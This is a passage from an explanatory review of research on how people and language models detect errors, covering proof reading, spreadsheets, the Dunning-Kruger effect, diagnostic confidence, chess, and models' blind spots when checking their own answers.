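This fits the explanation, but the evidence is not very strong. The difference was only just statistically significant, and six of the eight steps needed a warrant, so anyone who looked back more often in general would tend to score higher. Eye movements also show where people look but not why. Students, too, looked back more at steps that needed a warrant. They may have recognised those steps but put less effort into them, or been worse at recognising them.

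The eye movements also did not match how some mathematicians say they read. Several of Weber's participants had said they skim a proof for an overall picture, then go back for the details. On average, mathematicians in Inglis and Alcock's experiment did not look at the last line until half their reading time had passed. One said afterwards that she usually scans a proof first, but her eye movements showed that she hadn't done so.

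Weber's participants may have been describing how they read proofs for understanding, or how they read longer proofs. They may also have been wrong about their own habits, an example of what Flavell called false metacognitive knowledge. Inglis and Alcock point out that experts in many fields are poor at explaining their own methods.

### When experts disagree

The mathematicians split six to six on Proof 5, which concerns a familiar calculus result. The usual rule for integrating a power of x fails when the power is −1, because it would require dividing by zero. The proof adjusts the rule slightly, lets the power approach −1 and arrives at the correct answer, the natural logarithm of x.

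Inglis and Alcock offer two explanations for the split. Some mathematicians may have seen a problem that others missed. If so, those who accepted the proof and those who rejected it would probably agree soon after discussing it. Or they may have seen the same things but had different standards for how much a proof can leave out. In that case they might still disagree after a full discussion.

Their comments give some support to the second explanation. One mathematician objected that the proof did not make clear how it defined the exponential function and the logarithm, which textbooks usually define in terms of each other, but expected the argument to work. Another thought the proof was probably valid but worried about how much calculus it assumed. Both had noticed what was missing and were deciding how much it mattered. However, participants seldom explained why they accepted a proof, so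 the comments reveal little about what those who accepted this one had noticed.

The proof has other gaps that could fit either explanation. Near the end, for instance, it assumes without justification that the limit of the integrals is the integral of the limit. A mathematician might accept this step because it is easy to justify, or because they didn't notice the gap. Inglis and Alcock did not have the mathematicians discuss the proof with one another, so the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

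The mathematicians may have split because some were worse at detecting errors and missed one, or because they had different standards. If their standards differed, nobody can calculate a hit rate without first choosing which standard decides whether the proof is wrong. The same problem affects Proof 3, which seven mathematicians rejected and five accepted. It moves directly from "3 divides n × n" to "3 divides n". This step is almost the whole theorem, and it holds because 3 is prime, but the proof omits that reason.

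### Programs and spreadsheets

Vessey (1984) gave 16 professional programmers a sales-reporting program in COBOL, a language for business software, and had them think aloud while they looked for a single planted error. The program failed to reset a marker after moving on to a new sales branch in one version and to a new customer in the other.

The programmers received the program, some input data, and examples of the correct and incorrect output, so they knew from the start that something was wrong. The task tested whether they could locate and correct an error, but not whether they could detect one, whereas the people reading proofs had to decide whether there was an error at all.

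Vessey classed eight of the programmers as experts and eight as novices according to how well they grouped parts of the program into meaningful chunks. Someone who could do this would work through the program smoothly, while others would keep switching activities, rechecking the problem and returning to parts they had already read.

The experts tended to survey the program broadly before going into detail, and they thought about how its parts worked together. Some novices examined one part in depth too early. Others began with a broad survey but had trouble thinking of the program as a system.

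Vessey judged who was an expert by how they worked, so the finding that experts worked more smoothly is partly true by definition. The finding about broad surveys is more informative, but Vessey presented it as an idea for further testing.

These expert programmers worked differently in some ways from the mathematicians reading proofs. They surveyed the program first, while the mathematicians did not skim. An overview may matter more in a program of over 300 lines than in a proof that fits on one screen. Going back was a sign of a novice in Vessey's study, but the mathematicians looked back more than the students did. The mathematicians mostly returned to the line just before, perhaps to see how the next one followed from it, while Vessey's novices returned to sections of the program they had already inspected.

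In *An empirical study of spreadsheet error-finding performance*, Galletta, Abraham and colleagues (1993) separated accounting expertise from spreadsheet experience. They planted up to two errors in each of six small spreadsheets and asked 30 certified public accountants and 30 business students to find them. Some participants also had experience with spreadsheets. Although the errors were simple and conspicuous, participants found only about 55% of them on average.

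Accountants found more accounting errors than the students did, but they weren't faster. Spreadsheet experts worked faster than novices but were no better at finding errors in formulas. People with both kinds of expertise found the most errors in the least time.

An accountant can often tell what a figure should represent, and so has something to compare the spreadsheet with. Someone skilled with spreadsheets may move around one quickly without knowing what a particular formula was supposed to calculate. This would explain the results, although the experiment did not test it directly. The 55% is also only a hit rate, so it does not measure how often people flagged correct entries as errors.

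*Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection* (Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues, 1996) describes a later experiment in which 113 business students looked for eight errors. Panko's *Hitting the Wall* (1996) reports that they also missed about half, and that nobody in either experiment found every error. The lack of perfect scores is less surprising given that a person with an even chance of finding each of eight errors would find them all only about once in 256 attempts, if finding one did not affect the chance of finding another.

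## Do experts know better than novices when they are wrong?

Experts can usually tell better than novices which of their own answers are wrong. However, they can be confident in a wrong answer when a problem is unusually hard or looks more familiar than it is.

An expert can answer more questions correctly than a novice and still be worse at recognizing which of their own answers are wrong. Suppose an expert answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and doubts 2 of the 10 wrong answers, while a novice answers 40 correctly and doubts 45 of the 60 wrong ones. If neither doubts any right answers, the novice is the better judge of their own work, with a hit rate (the share of wrong answers doubted) of 75% against the expert's 20%. But the expert still leaves fewer errors unnoticed, 8 instead of 15.

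### The Dunning–Kruger effect

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) argued that in many subjects, people need the same skills to judge an answer as to produce one. Someone who doesn't know a grammar rule will break it and not notice the mistake. Because people normally choose the answer that seems best to them, those who can't see their mistakes will assume they did well.

Kruger and Dunning tested this idea in four studies of Cornell University undergraduates. In one, 65 students rated how funny some jokes were, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of professional comedians. In the others, students took tests of logical reasoning (45 students), grammar (84) and a kind of logic puzzle (140), then estimated how many questions they had answered correctly. Students in all four studies also estimated their percentile rank among their peers, where 50 is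 average. Kruger and Dunning sorted the students into quarters by score.

| Test | Quarter | Actual percentile | Estimated percentile on the test | Actual score | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | Bottom | 12 | 62 | 9.6 of 20 | 14.2 |
| Logical reasoning | Top | 86 | 68 | 16.9 of 20 | 14.0 |
| Grammar | Bottom | 10 | 61 | 9.2 of 20 | 12.9 |
| Grammar | Top | 89 | 70 | 16.4 of 20 | 16.9 |
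| Logic puzzles | Bottom | 13 | 53 | 0.3 of 10 | 5.5 |
| Logic puzzles | Top | 90 | 79 | 10 of 10 | about 9 |

In the humour study, students in the bottom quarter were at the 12th percentile on average but put their ability at the 58th.

On all three tests in the table, students in the bottom quarter ranked themselves lower than students in the top quarter ranked themselves, but the gap between the two estimates was far smaller than the real one. These students therefore don't fit the way people sometimes describe the Dunning–Kruger effect, as the least able thinking they are the best.

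Kruger and Dunning thought the best students underestimated their rank because they assumed other people had also done well. A few weeks after the grammar test, they invited the top and bottom quarters of scorers back to grade five other students' papers. The top students' grades followed the real scores more closely, with an average correlation of 0.66, compared with 0.37 for the bottom students. After grading, the top students raised their estimates of their own rank, while the bottom students did not lower theirs. The difference in grading accuracy supports the idea that grammatical skill helps people judge grammar, but the students were checking other people's work rather than their own.

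### The statistical objection

Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller replied in 2002 that the same pattern could come from regression to the mean and people's tendency to think they are better than average, even if low scorers had no special lack of insight. Regression to the mean occurs when two measures are only loosely related, so people who are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other. A very low test score, for instance, often reflects bad luck as well as low skill.

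Suppose everyone has the same weak insight into their rank. For every 10 percentile points someone's real rank is above or below 50, their estimate moves only 2 points from 50 in the same direction. Everyone then adds 15 points to their estimate because they think they are better than average.

| Quarter | Actual percentile | Estimate from weak insight | Estimate after adding 15 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
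| Bottom | 12.5 | 42.5 | 57.5 | +45 |
| Second | 37.5 | 47.5 | 62.5 | +25 |
| Third | 62.5 | 52.5 | 67.5 | +5 |
| Top | 87.5 | 57.5 | 72.5 | −15 |

The last column looks much like Kruger and Dunning's results, although everyone used the same rule.

Kruger and Dunning had anticipated part of this objection. They argued that regression alone should make the top quarter's errors as large as the bottom quarter's, but in their studies the bottom quarter's were nearly four times as large. They were right about regression alone, and in the example, weak insight makes the bottom quarter overestimate by 30 points and the top quarter underestimate by 30. But adding 15 points to every estimate changes these errors to 45 and 15 points, so the bottom quarter's error is three times the top quarter's.

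Their last study provides a better answer. Students solved the logic puzzles and estimated their scores. The researchers then gave a random half of the students a short lesson in solving such puzzles, while the other half did an unrelated task. Afterward, all the students marked each of their own answers as right or wrong and estimated their scores again.

Bottom-quarter students who had the lesson lowered their estimates of their own scores from 5.3 right answers to 1.0, while those who didn't raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3. Regression to the mean can't explain this difference, because the lesson came after the test and couldn't change anyone's score.

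The lesson also helped these students judge whether each of their answers was right. They judged 9.3 of their 10 answers correctly, compared with 3.5 for bottom-quarter students without the lesson. The students without the lesson got nearly every puzzle wrong, so they recognised only about a third of their errors. Because the ten puzzles were similar, their scores suggest that they used a wrong method throughout.

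Top-quarter students who had the lesson correctly judged whether their answers were right on 9.9 of 10 puzzles, on average. This is little evidence that they can catch errors, because they had answered every puzzle correctly, and a student who marked every answer "right" without looking would have scored 10. The study shows that learning the correct method helps people recognise their earlier errors, but not that strong students are better at noticing their own errors.

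### Later tests of the effect

Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) compared people's estimates of their own intelligence with their measured intelligence, among members of the general community rather than university students. If less able people have less insight, their estimates should fall further from the overall trend relating estimates to ability, or that trend should be curved. The researchers tested for both and concluded that people at all levels of intelligence misjudged their own to the same degree. Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, argues that this result came from how the original study recoded people's answers. Either way, rating one's general intelligence is different from judging the answers one has just given.

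Another way to test the objection is to sort people by something other than the score they are estimating, so that bad luck on the test can't put a student in the bottom group. In The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, defenders of the effect cite Feld and colleagues, who sorted students by their grades in earlier courses. The effect shrank somewhat but remained.

Prior expectations, as well as noise in test scores, could explain why low scorers overestimate themselves. Even a perfectly rational person combines evidence with what they already believed. Someone who expects to do fairly well, and gets only vague signs of failure during a test, should estimate a score between the one they expected and the one those signs suggest. This would lead low scorers to overestimate themselves even if they were as good as anyone else at judging their answers.

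In 2021, Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, compared this explanation with Kruger and Dunning's. They repeated the grammar and logical reasoning studies online, with 3,515 and 3,543 people. They also built a mathematical model of how people estimate their scores. At its centre is the chance that a person believes an answer is right:

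chance of believing an answer is right = (1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p)

Here p is the chance that someone of a given ability gets the question right, and ε is the chance that they misjudge their own answer. If p is 0.8 and ε is 0.1, the person will believe the answer is right 74% of the time. If ε is 0.5, the result is always 50%, whatever the person's ability. Their impressions of their answers then tell them nothing, and they have to rely on what they believed before the test. (The full model also allows for lucky guesses.)

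One version of the model gave everyone the same ε, while in the other, ε fell as scores rose, so better performers judged their answers more accurately. The two versions made nearly identical predictions when Jansen and colleagues divided people into quarters by score, as Kruger and Dunning had done. Jansen and colleagues needed thousands of participants because they could distinguish the versions only by looking at each score separately.

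The version of the model in which better performers judged their answers more accurately was a better fit for both tests. For grammar, ε fell from 0.45 for someone with no right answers to 0.35 for someone with a perfect score, and for logical reasoning from 0.5 to 0.35. So low scorers seemed to learn less from their own performance, but according to the model even the best performers were poor judges of their answers.

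The statistical evidence for this difference was strong, but allowing for it reduced the total squared error of the predictions by only about 1% for grammar and 1.6% for logical reasoning. Much of the remaining error probably comes from differences between people with the same score, which neither version of the model is meant to explain. Participants estimated only their total scores, so Jansen and colleagues had to infer how well people judged individual answers.

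Low scorers overestimate themselves more than others do. Poorer insight explains some of this, but much of the pattern can be explained without it. McIntosh and colleagues (2019) found the same pattern in movement and memory tasks but rejected poor insight as its cause.

Kruger and Dunning expected the effect mainly where knowing the subject is what makes a person good at it, as in grammar or logic. A basketball coach, by contrast, may know exactly how to dunk and also know that he can't. People also need to know enough to produce an answer that seems plausible, so few overestimate their ability to translate Slovenian proverbs.

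### Doctors' confidence in their diagnoses

Researchers can measure people's awareness of their errors more directly by asking how confident they are in each answer. In *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology* (Helm, Baroz and colleagues, 2026), nearly 70 medical students, dermatology residents (doctors training in the specialty) and qualified dermatologists diagnosed skin conditions from 50 photographs, choosing from three options each time. They rated their confidence from 33%, a pure guess, to 100%, and then chose what to do next.

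Students were overconfident by 14.8 percentage points on average, residents by 5.5 and dermatologists by 6.3. Helm and colleagues used a measure called gamma to test whether people were more confident when they were right. Like AUROC, gamma compares pairs of one right and one wrong answer. It ignores ties, and it equals the share of pairs in which the right answer had the higher confidence minus the share in which the wrong answer did. Random confidence ratings therefore give 0 instead of 0.5.

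Gamma, which measures how well confidence tracks accuracy, was 0.35 for dermatologists, 0.23 for residents and 0.07 for students. When dermatologists' confidence differed between a right answer and a wrong one, they were more confident in the right one about two-thirds of the time. Students did little better than chance, though their low figure may partly reflect how often they guessed.

Dermatologists and residents did not differ significantly in accuracy, overconfidence or gamma, but they used their confidence differently. Dermatologists were more likely to choose further tests, a second opinion or treatment when unsure, and to do nothing when sure. This link between confidence and decisions was much weaker among residents, and students showed no reliable link. Experience may therefore have improved control more than monitoring at this stage, although the study can't show that the dermatologists'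 decisions were better for patients.

Even the dermatologists were somewhat overconfident, and physicians can be much more so when a case is hard. *Bold and Wrong*, published by the medical malpractice insurer CRICO, describes a study by Meyer and colleagues (2013). They asked 118 general internists in the United States to diagnose four written cases, two easier and two harder. The doctors received the information in stages, as they might with a real patient, and rated their confidence from 0 to 10 after each stage.

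The doctors diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4. If a rating of 7.2 means 72% sure, they were overconfident by about 17 percentage points on the easier cases and 58 on the harder ones.

More confident doctors asked for fewer additional tests, so misplaced confidence could keep them from finding the correct diagnosis. They did ask for more reference materials when a case was harder, which suggests they noticed some of the difficulty.

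Meyer and colleagues did not include novices, so their results don't show whether experience made the doctors more or less overconfident. They also chose two cases known to be difficult. A doctor who is well calibrated over a year of ordinary patients could still be badly overconfident about an illness that looks like a more common one. The study shows that experienced doctors often can't tell when they have met such a case.

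### A good solution can hide a better one

In *Inflexibility of Experts* (2008), Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet studied how familiarity can mislead experts. They asked chess players to find the quickest way to win from a position with two solutions. One was a smothered mate in five moves, a famous checkmate in which a player sacrifices the queen so that the opponent's own piece blocks the king's escape. The other was less familiar but took only three moves.

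Players who missed the shorter solution then saw almost the same position, with one bishop moved so that the smothered mate no longer worked. Weaker players saw only this second version. The table gives each group's skill in standard deviations above the average rated player.

| Players | Skill above average | Found the shorter win when the familiar one was available | Found it when the familiar one was not available |
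|---|---|---|---|
| International masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | Not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | Not tested | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | Not tested | 0% |

All the stronger players could find the three-move win, but the familiar solution kept many of them from seeing it. It reduced their performance to about the level of players three standard deviations weaker, who would almost never beat them in a game. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a mental set.

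All the players noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter win. Those who found one did so after searching for about 7 to 10 more seconds, and those who didn't gave up after about as long.

*Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008) reports the eye movements of another group of chess players, all candidate masters. The players said they were looking for a better solution, but they kept looking at squares that mattered for the one they had already found. They believed they were checking for alternatives while their first idea still directed their attention. Like some of the mathematicians who described how they read proofs, they gave a mistaken account of what they were doing.

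The effect also lasted when the familiar solution was no longer available. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (2010) reports that players who had already seen the first position solved the second position in 78 seconds, while players of similar skill who hadn't seen the first took 37 seconds.

Other strong players didn't expect these results. Bilalić and colleagues showed both solutions to 12 experts and asked how many players at each level would find the shorter one. Their predictions were 59% for candidate masters, 74% for masters and 86% for international masters, all far too high. One expert insisted that no master would miss the shorter win.

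All the grandmasters, who were stronger still, found the three-move win despite seeing the familiar one first, so these results don't mean that expertise makes people less flexible. In a second experiment with more ordinary positions, stronger players were again less likely to miss the best move. Missing the three-move win is also a different kind of error from a wrong diagnosis, because the smothered mate still wins the game and nothing prompts the player to keep looking.

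### When experience helps

In *Inexpert calibration of comprehension* (1987), Arthur Glenberg and William Epstein had physics students and music students read texts on both subjects and rate how well they would be able to answer questions about each one. The more expertise students had in a subject, the less accurately they judged which of its texts they had understood. Glenberg and Epstein suggested that students based their ratings on how well they knew the subject in general rather than how well they had understood the particular text. A physics student might then feel confident about every physics text, including one they had misread.

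General confidence of this kind can still help people compare subjects. A physics student is usually right to expect to do better on physics than on music theory, but that confidence doesn't help the student find their errors in physics.

*Confidence and certainty in medical diagnoses within acute healthcare* (Aiyer, Higham and Yeung, 2026) reviewed 77 studies and found that more experienced clinicians were not always better calibrated. Of the 33 studies that analysed how well confidence matched accuracy, some found overconfidence and others underconfidence. More experienced clinicians did seem better at recognising complex cases and adjusting their confidence. They were also less likely to treat neutral information as support for the diagnosis they had already made.

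The results may be mixed partly because confidence and accuracy depend on different things. Aiyer and colleagues suggest that accuracy depends more on medical knowledge and the quality of the information a doctor gathers, while confidence depends more on years of experience and the amount of information. In one study they reviewed, extra information raised doctors' confidence even when it had no diagnostic value.

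Experience is more likely to improve self-knowledge when people find out whether they were right. In some of the reviewed studies, feedback during training improved doctors' calibration. In ordinary practice, doctors may never learn that a diagnosis was wrong, for example if the patient recovers anyway or goes to another hospital. Aiyer and colleagues warn that, without clear feedback, doctors may act as if they had been told they were right. Years of practice can then make doctors more confident without making them better at recognising their errors.

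## Why are one's own errors harder to see than someone else's?

People seem to find fewer errors in their own work than in other people's. They judge their own reasoning less critically, and whatever misled them the first time can mislead them again. Language models are also more likely to miss their own errors, though partly for other reasons.

### Students and their own spreadsheets

In his 1996 experiment, Panko asked 72 business students to make a spreadsheet for a bid to build a wall of either brick or lava rock. The wall was 20 feet long, 6 feet tall and 2 feet thick. A crew of two would work three eight-hour days at $10 an hour each, plus 20% for benefits. Brick cost $2 per cubic foot and lava rock $3, and the bid had to include a 30% profit margin. The students did the task at home in 45 minutes, and most of them rated it easy.

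Even so, 27 of the 72 spreadsheets were wrong. The most common mistake, which accounted for 11 of the 30 errors, was forgetting that the crew had two people. That mistake lowers the brick bid from $1,373 to $998, which doesn't look strange.

Panko then gave most of the students 20 minutes of instruction on finding errors and handed back their own spreadsheets, without saying whether they contained any. Of the 19 students with faulty spreadsheets, three fixed them and 12 changed nothing. The other four made changes but still had the wrong answer, and one of them went from two errors to three. None of the students with correct spreadsheets changed anything. Students were evidently reluctant to alter finished work, so some may have had doubts they didn't act on.

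Only 16% of these students fixed their spreadsheets, while the accountants and students in Galletta and colleagues' experiments found about half of the errors planted in spreadsheets they hadn't made. Panko suggested that people may be worse at checking their own spreadsheets because the way of thinking that caused an error can also hide it.

The comparison is only suggestive, because the two sets of errors may not have been equally hard to find. More than half of the wall-bid errors were omissions, which people seldom notice. The students had also had a chance to correct their mistakes as they worked, and Panko found no typing errors in the cells that held numbers. Unlike the planted errors, the errors that remained were ones the students had already missed.

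The spreadsheets and instructions differed too. Galletta's were well laid out, but the students often crammed several quantities into one cell, which made their work hard to read. Galletta's participants were asked to find errors, while Panko's didn't know whether there were any, and also had to fix the error. A fairer test would have given each faulty spreadsheet both to its author and to another student.

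### Judging one's own argument as a stranger's

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, came closer to a controlled test by tricking people into judging their own arguments. Online, 237 people solved five short logic problems, choosing one of five answers to each and explaining their choice. They then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their own answer and a different answer and explanation, supposedly from another participant, and could change their answer.

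On the fourth problem, people saw a false reminder of their earlier answer. Those who had given an invalid answer, meaning one that didn't follow logically, were told they had given the valid one. Those who had given the valid answer were told they had given the most common invalid one. The answer and explanation presented as someone else's were their own.

In a second experiment, 174 people gave a quick answer, explained it and had a chance to change it, and then went through the same deception. At the end of both experiments, people were asked whether they had noticed the deception. The main results come from those who said they hadn't.

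| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Said they had noticed | 53% | 46% |
| Rejected their own argument, among those who hadn't noticed | 56% | 58% |
| Rejected it when their answer was invalid | 66% | 69% |
| Rejected it when their answer was valid | 41% | 43% |

More than half of these participants rejected an argument they had written a few minutes earlier. They rejected arguments for invalid answers more often than those for valid ones, so they weren't just being contrary, but they also rejected many of their good arguments. If rejecting an argument for an invalid answer counts as a hit, the second experiment gives a hit rate of 69%, a false alarm rate of 43% and a d′ of about 0.7.

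The same people had shown no such ability when they wrote the arguments. At that stage they changed 20% of their invalid answers and 24% of their valid ones. They were already seeing the problem for the second time then, so seeing it again is unlikely to explain, alone, why they did better later.

About half the participants noticed the deception, and those with the right answer were more likely to notice. In the first experiment, 64% of them noticed, compared with 41% of those with a wrong answer. In the second, the figures were 61% and 30%. Wrong answers were therefore overrepresented among the remaining participants, which raised the overall rejection rates because people rejected arguments for wrong answers more often. Weighting right and wrong answers by their shares in the whole group lowers those rates only slightly, to about 53% and 54%.

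Even with that adjustment, we can't know how the people who noticed the deception would have judged their own arguments if they hadn't noticed. People who understand exactly why an answer is right may be more likely both to recognise their own argument and to accept it, so the figures of 41% and 43% may be too high for people in general. Some of those who said they had noticed may also have been mistaken. Only 32% of them in the first experiment and 40% in the second could identify which of the five problems the researchers had altered, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

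A harder problem is that the deception made people think both that someone else had written the argument and that they disagreed with its conclusion. Trouche and colleagues expected disagreement to matter because earlier research had found that people examine an argument only superficially when they agree with its conclusion, whoever wrote it. People might examine a stranger's argument just as superficially if it reached the same wrong answer as their own. They also saw two rival answers side by side, which may have prompted a comparison that writing an argument for one of them did not.

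### Why people miss their own errors

A mistaken assumption can carry over from the first attempt into the check. A student who read the wall problem as describing one worker may read it the same way again, and then every figure will seem right. In Trouche's experiments, however, people rejected about two-thirds of their own invalid arguments when they thought someone else had written them. They could often recognize their mistakes on those problems, at least with another answer in front of them.

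People may also examine other people's arguments more strictly. Trouche and colleagues connect this to a theory that reasoning works best in discussion. A speaker can reasonably start with a weak argument, because the listener's objections will show what needs improving. The listener has more to lose from accepting a bad argument, so they have reason to be careful. On this theory, judging one's own arguments leniently does little harm in a conversation but can be harmful when a person works alone. The experiments fit the theory, but they would also fit the simpler account that people stop looking once they have a satisfying answer.

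A third possibility is that people see what they meant to write. In *The Generation Effect in Reading and Proofreading*, Daneman and Stainton (1993) had people spend 30 minutes writing an essay on student life and proofread it 20 minutes later. The errors included "student like" for "student life". People found fewer errors in their own essays than in unfamiliar essays by others.

Some familiarity helped, though. People found more errors in someone else's essay when they had already read a correct version of it than when they had never seen it. After a second experiment in which people waited two weeks before proofreading, Daneman and Stainton concluded that writers probably miss their own errors because they know the text extremely well, not because they wrote it.

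Knowing what they meant to write helps people catch a slip as they make it, but when they reread a familiar page, it may lead them to read the intended word without properly looking at the one that is there.

These explanations suit different errors. Familiarity could easily hide a typing mistake, but it explains the missing worker less naturally, since the students probably never had the right crew in mind. Leniency could affect almost any check, because a person who checks only briefly will miss errors of every kind.

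### Putting the same error in a model's own words or a user's

With a language model, researchers can keep an error the same and change only where it appears in the conversation. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) did this with 14 openly available non-reasoning models. In one condition, the user's message contained a wrong solution and the model replied to it. In the other, Tsui inserted the same solution into the model's own turn, as though the model had just written it, and let the model continue. The table shows the average share of problems the models went on to answer correctly.

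| Problems | Error in user's message | Error in model's own turn | Error in own turn, then the word "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 286 trivial questions, such as 1 + 1 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| 1,313 school maths problems with inserted errors | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| 448 harder maths problems with real errors by language models | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Tsui calls the gap a blind spot and measures it like this:

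blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's own turn ÷ share corrected in the user's message)

For the school maths problems, the averages in the table give a relative gap of 79% (1 − 18.3 ÷ 88.1). The average over all models and problems was 64.5%. Lack of knowledge can't explain the gap, because the models could correct the same errors when a user seemed to have made them.

Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, had a smaller average blind spot of 41.4%. It corrected nearly all the trivial errors in a user's message but only 42.7% of those in its own turn. Reasoning models corrected errors in their own turn about as often as those in a user's message, and some did so slightly more often.

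Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, with no further training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. Tsui traces the blind spot to the text that developers use to train models to answer questions. In most of the ordinary training sets Tsui examined, at least half the examples contained no such words. In two sets written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 in one set and 170 in the other. A model trained mostly on polished answers has had few examples of an answer that goes wrong and then recovers, so it tends to continue without correcting the error, and adding "Wait" makes a correction more likely.

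Tsui also trained one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 5,306 examples that included corrections, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. On the trivial questions, its success at correcting errors in its own turn rose from about 14% to 62%, while its success with users' errors fell from about 80% to 68%. Both changes narrow the gap, but most of the narrowing came from the model getting better at correcting its own errors.

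In another test, Tsui altered the same model's internal activity to resemble the activity produced by an error in a user's message. On the school maths problems, this raised the share of errors it corrected in its own turn from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%, compared with 65.2% for errors in a user's message. The model's internal record of whose turn it is therefore affects whether it corrects an error, but doesn't account for the whole gap. "Wait" hardly changed this part of the model's activity, so the word must work mainly in some other way.

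All the solutions in the benchmark were wrong, so it doesn't measure false alarms. Seeing "Wait" after a correct answer might lead a model to change it to a wrong one.

The models also hadn't made most of these errors themselves, so Tsui ran a separate test with errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected. When the same errors appeared in a user's message, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. For one of the two sources of errors, excluding olympiad-level problems raised the figures only to between 10.5% and 12.5%. Like Panko's students, these models were looking at errors they had already let pass, and some of the problems may have been too hard for them. The location of an error makes a large difference when the model knows enough to correct it, but moving the models' own errors into a user's message led them to correct few.

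In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect when models rated computer code. Models tended to judge code as more correct when it appeared in their own turn than when the same code appeared in a user's message. The effect was strongest for code they had written themselves. Telling a model who had written the code made little difference. The people in Trouche's experiments, by contrast, were simply told that the argument was someone else's, although they were also told that they disagreed with it.

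If position matters this much, it might help to have a model review its work in a new conversation. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this in a small study of 30 documents and programs with 150 planted errors. Reviews in a new conversation had an F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real, of 28.6%. A single review in the original conversation scored 27.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The new conversation did do better than a second review in the original one, which scored 21.7%. Because Song planted the errors, the study didn't test whether a model repeats the reasoning behind its own mistakes.

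### Checking itself, a relative or an unrelated model

A model may be worse at checking its own answers than those of other models, even when it can't tell which are its own. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models on nine kinds of task, including sudoku, mathematics and factual questions. Models checked their own answers, those of other models in the same family (a group of related models of different sizes, such as Llama 3 or Qwen3), and those of unrelated models. The instructions always described the answer as a student's.

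Lu and colleagues measured how much a checker could help with what they call verifier gain:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

For example, suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a checker accepts 72 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones. Then 90% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 10 percentage points over the model's original 80%. Accuracy would improve by roughly this much if the model retried each question until the checker accepted an answer.

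Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking those of unrelated models. More accurate models were more likely than weaker ones to accept wrong answers from themselves and from models in the same family, but slightly less likely to accept them from unrelated models. In a comparison of 12 models, a model accepted another's wrong answers more often when their solutions were more alike, both within and between families.

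Some of the difference in gain could have a simpler cause. A model that is right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 percentage points by checking itself, but a weaker model's results have more room to improve. The weaker model's errors may also be easier to spot.

Models that check their work as they go may also gain little from another check, because the errors left in their answers are often ones an earlier check missed. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1% to 2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

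*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) better accounted for how easy the errors were to spot. It used six small models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six, in a new conversation and without being told which model had produced them. The analysis allowed for some models accepting almost any answer and some models' errors being more convincing than others'.

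All six models were still more likely to accept their own errors than those of others. Depending on the model, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. A model that accepted 50% of comparable errors by others would therefore accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

Jin and colleagues then had the models answer the questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers. In 79% of cases, the new answer was the same as the old error or compatible with it. This suggests that the models often accepted their errors because whatever caused the wrong answer the first time did so again, rather than because seeing the old answer swayed them.

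When a model's second attempt disagreed with an answer it had accepted, a narrower question sometimes exposed the error. The researchers had the model look for the one visible detail that would decide between the two answers, without showing it either answer. This overturned 23.9% of the wrong answers the model had accepted and 12.1% of the right ones. The models were small and answered questions about images, so the figures may not apply to larger models or to errors in a written chain of reasoning.

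### Do people and models miss their own errors for the same reasons?

People and models both find their own errors harder to see than someone else's, but the evidence doesn't establish a shared cause. The most likely one is that the knowledge and assumptions that led to an error also affect the check. Jin and colleagues found good evidence of this in models by having them answer again. Panko suspected the same in people, but his experiment couldn't separate this effect from those of omissions and untidy spreadsheets.

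Familiarity may also make errors harder to see for both people and models. Khullar and colleagues cite research suggesting that models rate their own writing higher because it is more predictable to them. Daneman and Stainton's writers also did worse with text they knew very well. But familiarity would have to affect people and models differently, because a person may skim a familiar sentence while a model processes every word.

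The blind spot that Tsui found in language models seems to have a separate cause. It depends on whether the error is in the model's turn or the user's, and it shrinks when a model's training includes more corrections. Tsui suggests that models acquired it from people's preference for polished answers. If so, it reflects what people like to write and read, and doesn't show that people overlook their own errors for the same reason.

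Two experiments with people would help settle the matter. Researchers could have people solve a problem again without seeing their first answer and count how often they repeat their original error, as Jin and colleagues did with models. They could also show people an argument for a conclusion they already accept and change only who supposedly wrote it. If people still judged the argument more harshly when it was attributed to a stranger, disagreement couldn't fully explain Trouche's results.

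## Does asking a language model to check its answer improve it?

Asking a language model to check its answer improves accuracy on some tasks and reduces it on others. It helps most when an answer is much easier to check than to find, as in many logic puzzles. On other questions, models often change right answers to wrong ones, and they can do this more often than they correct mistakes.

### Answer, critique and revision

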